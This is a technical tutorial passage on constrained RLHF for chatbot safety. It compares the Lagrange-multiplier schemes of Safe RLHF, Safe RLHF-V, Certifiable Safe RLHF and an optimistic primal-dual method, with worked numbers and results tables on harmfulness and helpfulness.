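A chatbot should be helpful without giving harmful answers, but it can avoid all harm by refusing every request. Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a network called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and PPO trains the language model to write responses that score highly. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) added a cost model for harm and a single Lagrange multiplier.

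Annotators ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled each one safe or unsafe. The reward model learned from the helpfulness rankings. The cost model learned from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, so that harmful responses should get a cost above zero and harmless ones a cost below zero. The limit applies to the average cost over all prompts.

The multiplier follows the log-space update with the chain rule, whose general behaviour an earlier section derived:

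ln λ ← ln λ + ηλg.

The paper writes α for the learning rate η and J_C for the violation g. It estimates average cost with a moving average of the cost model's recent scores. If λ = 1, η = 0.01, the limit is 0 and the moving average is 2, then ln λ rises from 0 to 0.02, and λ becomes about 1.02.

### Why the KL penalty is split

RLHF normally subtracts a KL penalty from the reward to keep the language model close to a reference model, usually its state before this stage of training. For each token (a word or part of a word), let k be the logarithm of the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the reference model. Ordinary RLHF subtracts βk from the reward. Dai and colleagues subtract half of it from the reward and add the other half to the cost:

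r̂ = r − (β/2)k and ĉ = c + (β/2)k.

The normalized objective is then

(r̂ − λĉ)/(1 + λ) = [r − λc − (β/2)(1 + λ)k]/(1 + λ) = (r − λc)/(1 + λ) − (β/2)k.

The factor 1 + λ cancels, so the KL penalty always has weight β/2, or 0.05 at the paper's β of 0.1. The weight stays constant only if the penalty is split equally between the reward and the cost. If a share s of the penalty were in the reward and the rest in the cost, the weight would be β[s + λ(1 − s)]/(1 + λ), which moves from βs towards β(1 − s) as λ grows. With the whole penalty in the reward, the weight would fall from 0.1 at λ = 0 to 0.01 at λ = 9, so the model would be freer to drift from the reference as the penalty on harm grew.

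Like OmniSafe's entropy bonus, a KL penalty of constant weight still becomes stronger relative to the reward as λ rises.

### Settings and results of Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot, in three rounds. The last column applies their update rule to a steady violation of 2.

| Round | Starting value λ0 | Learning rate η | Limit on average cost | Updates until λ reaches 5 |
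|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 41 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.04 | −3 | 24 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.04 | −3 | 11 |

These starting values give cost a third or half of the total weight from the first update, while most of the robot libraries start λ at or near zero. The paper lists no cap on λ. A public training script reportedly uses λ0 = 1, a higher learning rate of 0.1 and a cap of 5. Without the cap, the same violation at that rate would raise λ above 5 at the fifth update and to about 1,750 at the seventh, so the cap is necessary with those settings.

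Human evaluators judged 53.08 percent of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45 percent after the third round. Their ratings of helpfulness also rose. But each round also added new preference data, and the second and third added prompts written to provoke harmful answers, so the improvement is weak evidence about the effect of the multiplier settings.

A more direct test compared the learned multiplier with seven fixed penalty weights: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 judged each trained model against Alpaca-7B. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results, but the learned multiplier did better than both. The paper shows the win rates only in a plot and reports no repeated runs, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

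The high fixed weights may have done badly partly because a weaker KL penalty allowed the models to drift further from the reference. The formula for the fixed-weight runs subtracts the weighted cost from the reward. If those runs kept the ordinary KL penalty of 0.1 and did not divide the objective, their penalty matched Safe RLHF's at a weight of 1. At a weight of 10, Safe RLHF's penalty would be 0.55 in the same units, 5.5 times as strong as theirs.

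### A capped multiplier for models that see images

*Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends Safe RLHF to models that take images as well as text. The researchers found that a plain multiplier update could make these models collapse, so they capped λ. Their main text gives a projected update with this cap, while their appendix repeats Safe RLHF's log-space update and its division by 1 + λ. The two rules behave very differently at small λ, and the researchers do not say which one produced their results.

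In the reported training run, λ rose quickly to the cap, stayed there while the model became safer, then oscillated and finally fell to zero. The cap therefore set the penalty's strength for much of the early training.

Ji and colleagues also varied the starting value on one model, Qwen2-VL-7B. With a learned multiplier, the final win rates for helpfulness and safety stayed near 70 percent whatever the starting value. When they held λ fixed at its starting value, the results depended strongly on that value, and extreme values made the model produce gibberish. This is the clearest evidence from language models that the starting value matters little when λ can adapt. If λ soon hits the cap from any starting value, the penalty is much the same across runs from then on. The result may not hold without a cap or with a much slower update.

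### The case for a fixed penalty

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, drop the learned multiplier. They argue that it needs tedious tuning and makes training unstable, and that its guarantees hold only for an average over training, which is useless for a large model because nobody can average its policies. They instead maximize

J_R − λ max(0, g)

with a fixed λ. Unlike an ordinary fixed weight, this penalty disappears once the average cost is within the limit, so a large λ does not keep pushing cost down.

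According to their theorem, if no reward exceeds R_max in absolute value and λ is at least R_max/ε, the best policy for this objective earns at least as much reward as the best policy within the limit and exceeds the limit by at most ε. The proof implicitly assumes that the best policy within the limit has a non-negative average reward. If rewards can be negative, λ has to be at least 2R_max/ε.

By the exchange-rate argument from the first section, a policy that exceeds the limit by δ gets at most λ*δ more reward than the best policy within the limit, and the penalty subtracts λδ. Any fixed λ above λ* therefore makes the violating policy score lower, but the designer still has to find such a value. Pandit and colleagues chose λ = 20 by trying several values, and they acknowledge that the choice depends on the task. At λ = 30, every response in their test was safe, but many became less helpful.

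They also tried a multiplier that varied between 3 and 10, and about half of the responses to jailbreak prompts (prompts designed to get around safety training) were still unsafe. They attribute this to the instability of a changing multiplier. But the penalty was also two to seven times weaker than their usual one, so a fixed λ of 10 might have done no better.

The main results are stronger evidence. On the 200 prompts of JailbreakBench, a public test set, human evaluators found 86 unsafe responses from Safe RLHF and 17 from the new method. Pandit and colleagues had also replaced the cost model with a classifier trained on safe and unsafe labels, so they ran a separate experiment to measure the effect of each change. The table gives the percentage of JailbreakBench responses that human evaluators judged safe, and the percentage they judged both safe and helpful.

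| Cost model | Penalty | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Learned | 57.0% | 47.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| New classifier | Learned | 71.0% | 64.5% |
| New classifier | Fixed | 91.5% | 85.5% |

With Safe RLHF's cost model, the fixed penalty raised the share of safe responses by 10.5 percentage points. With 200 prompts, the standard error of that difference is about 5 points, not counting variation between training runs. With the new classifier, the gain was 20.5 points, too large for the choice of prompts to explain.

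The best reply is that the learned multiplier may have been badly tuned for the new classifier. Safe RLHF's costs are unbounded and its limit was as low as −3, whereas the classifier's costs lie between 0 and 1. A violation of 2 on the old scale might be 0.1 on the new one. At that violation, with λ0 = 1 and η = 0.04, Safe RLHF's update rule would take about 240 steps to reach λ = 20, the fixed penalty's value from the start. The paper gives no multiplier settings for these runs. A fair comparison would tune η for each cost model, as the designers tuned their fixed λ.

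The fixed penalty also switches on and off between batches. It has its full weight of 20 when a batch's average cost is above the limit, and a weight of zero otherwise. Control engineers call this on-off control. If the task needs an average weight of 2, training settles where about one batch in ten triggers the penalty. On-off control accumulates no error, so it avoids the lag of a learned multiplier, but it makes the policy's gradient jump between batches, and the method does not divide by 1 + λ to limit those jumps.

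### A convergence proof for the latest policy

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, address the complaint about averages while keeping the multiplier. Their method predicts the next policy and multiplier, then uses the predictions to compute the actual updates. They prove that the latest policy and multiplier converge to the optimum, with an error bound that shrinks by a constant factor per update.

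The proof requires a KL penalty, bounded rewards, a policy that satisfies every constraint with a margin, and a reference model that gives every response at least some minimum probability. It covers exact updates over all possible policies. For neural networks, it shows only that the error shrinks to a level set by errors in the policy updates. This version also assumes that small changes in the network's parameters change its log-probabilities only slightly, and that some network with the chosen architecture satisfies the constraints with a margin.

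The guaranteed rate can be slow. With one constraint, rewards of at most 10 and β = 0.1, the bound takes at least 208 updates to halve under the paper's suggested step sizes.

Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with two possible responses, where the better-rewarded one must have a probability of at most 0.3. With step sizes of 0.6, the standard method oscillates and fails to converge, while their method converges. A linear approximation near the solution shows that the standard method also converges if both step sizes are below about 0.24. It also converges at 0.6, though slowly, if the multiplier's update uses the new policy instead of the old one.

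The language model experiment used an optimistic update for ln λ, which replaces the latest gradient g_t with the prediction 2g_t − g_{t−1}. Apart from a constant, these steps sum to the running total of all gradients plus the latest one. This is a PI controller with equal proportional and integral gains, so the update provides the same kind of damping that Stooke and colleagues added for robots.

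The experiment used Alpaca-7B with Safe RLHF's reward and cost models. To make the standard method unstable, Li and colleagues set the multiplier's step size to 0.5, at least 12 times the rates in Safe RLHF, and the policy's learning rate to about five times Safe RLHF's. The optimistic method met the constraint and kept a competitive reward, while the standard method ended less safe. This is evidence that the optimistic update still works when the multiplier changes too fast. It is still unclear whether it beats a standard update with a sensible learning rate.

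### What carries over from robot control

Language model runs may have as many multiplier updates as robot runs. Li and colleagues' dataset has about 27,000 training prompts. Dai and colleagues list 16 prompts per device but not the number of devices. If there were eight devices and one multiplier update per batch, one pass over Li and colleagues' dataset would take 211 updates and three passes would take 633, compared with 333 in a Safety Gym run. The advice to match η to the length of the run and the units of cost therefore applies to language models too.

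The reasons for starting λ low are weaker in language model fine-tuning than in robot control. A robot may fail to learn to walk under an early penalty, but a language model can already write fluent answers before this training begins. But early violation also does less damage, because the harmful responses go to a cost model and not to users. The final model's cost and helpfulness therefore matter more than the cost rate during training.

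A log-space multiplier could recover even more slowly here than in robot tasks, because these costs can fall far below the limit. Suppose λ starts at 1 with η = 0.04, and the average cost stays 5 below the limit for 200 updates. λ then falls to about 0.024. If the model later learns a harmful behaviour that raises the average cost to 2 above the limit, λ needs about 490 updates to return to 0.5. A lower bound on λ would prevent this, as it would with softplus.

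The largest difference is in how the cost is measured. Safety Gym counts unsafe steps exactly, whereas a cost model makes mistakes. In Dai and colleagues' tests, Safe RLHF's cost model correctly classified 84.5 to 95.6 percent of responses as safe or unsafe, depending on the round. Pandit and colleagues obtained a much worse result on 1,000 examples from the same project, with the cost model marking 422 of 466 safe responses as unsafe. They may have used a different version of the model or a different cut-off.

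A moving average reduces random errors but not systematic ones. If the cost model scores every response one point too low, the multiplier will keep the true average cost one point above the limit, and no choice of η or λ0 can correct that. More training data can help. Ji and colleagues' cost model ranked 54.5 percent of pairs correctly when trained on 5,000 comparisons, barely better than chance, and 79.3 percent when trained on 15,000.

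Even with a perfect cost model, a policy can meet a limit on average cost and still produce harmful responses. If nine responses in ten have a cost of −5 and the tenth has a cost of 5, the average is −4. That satisfies Safe RLHF's strictest limit of −3, although one response in ten is harmful.
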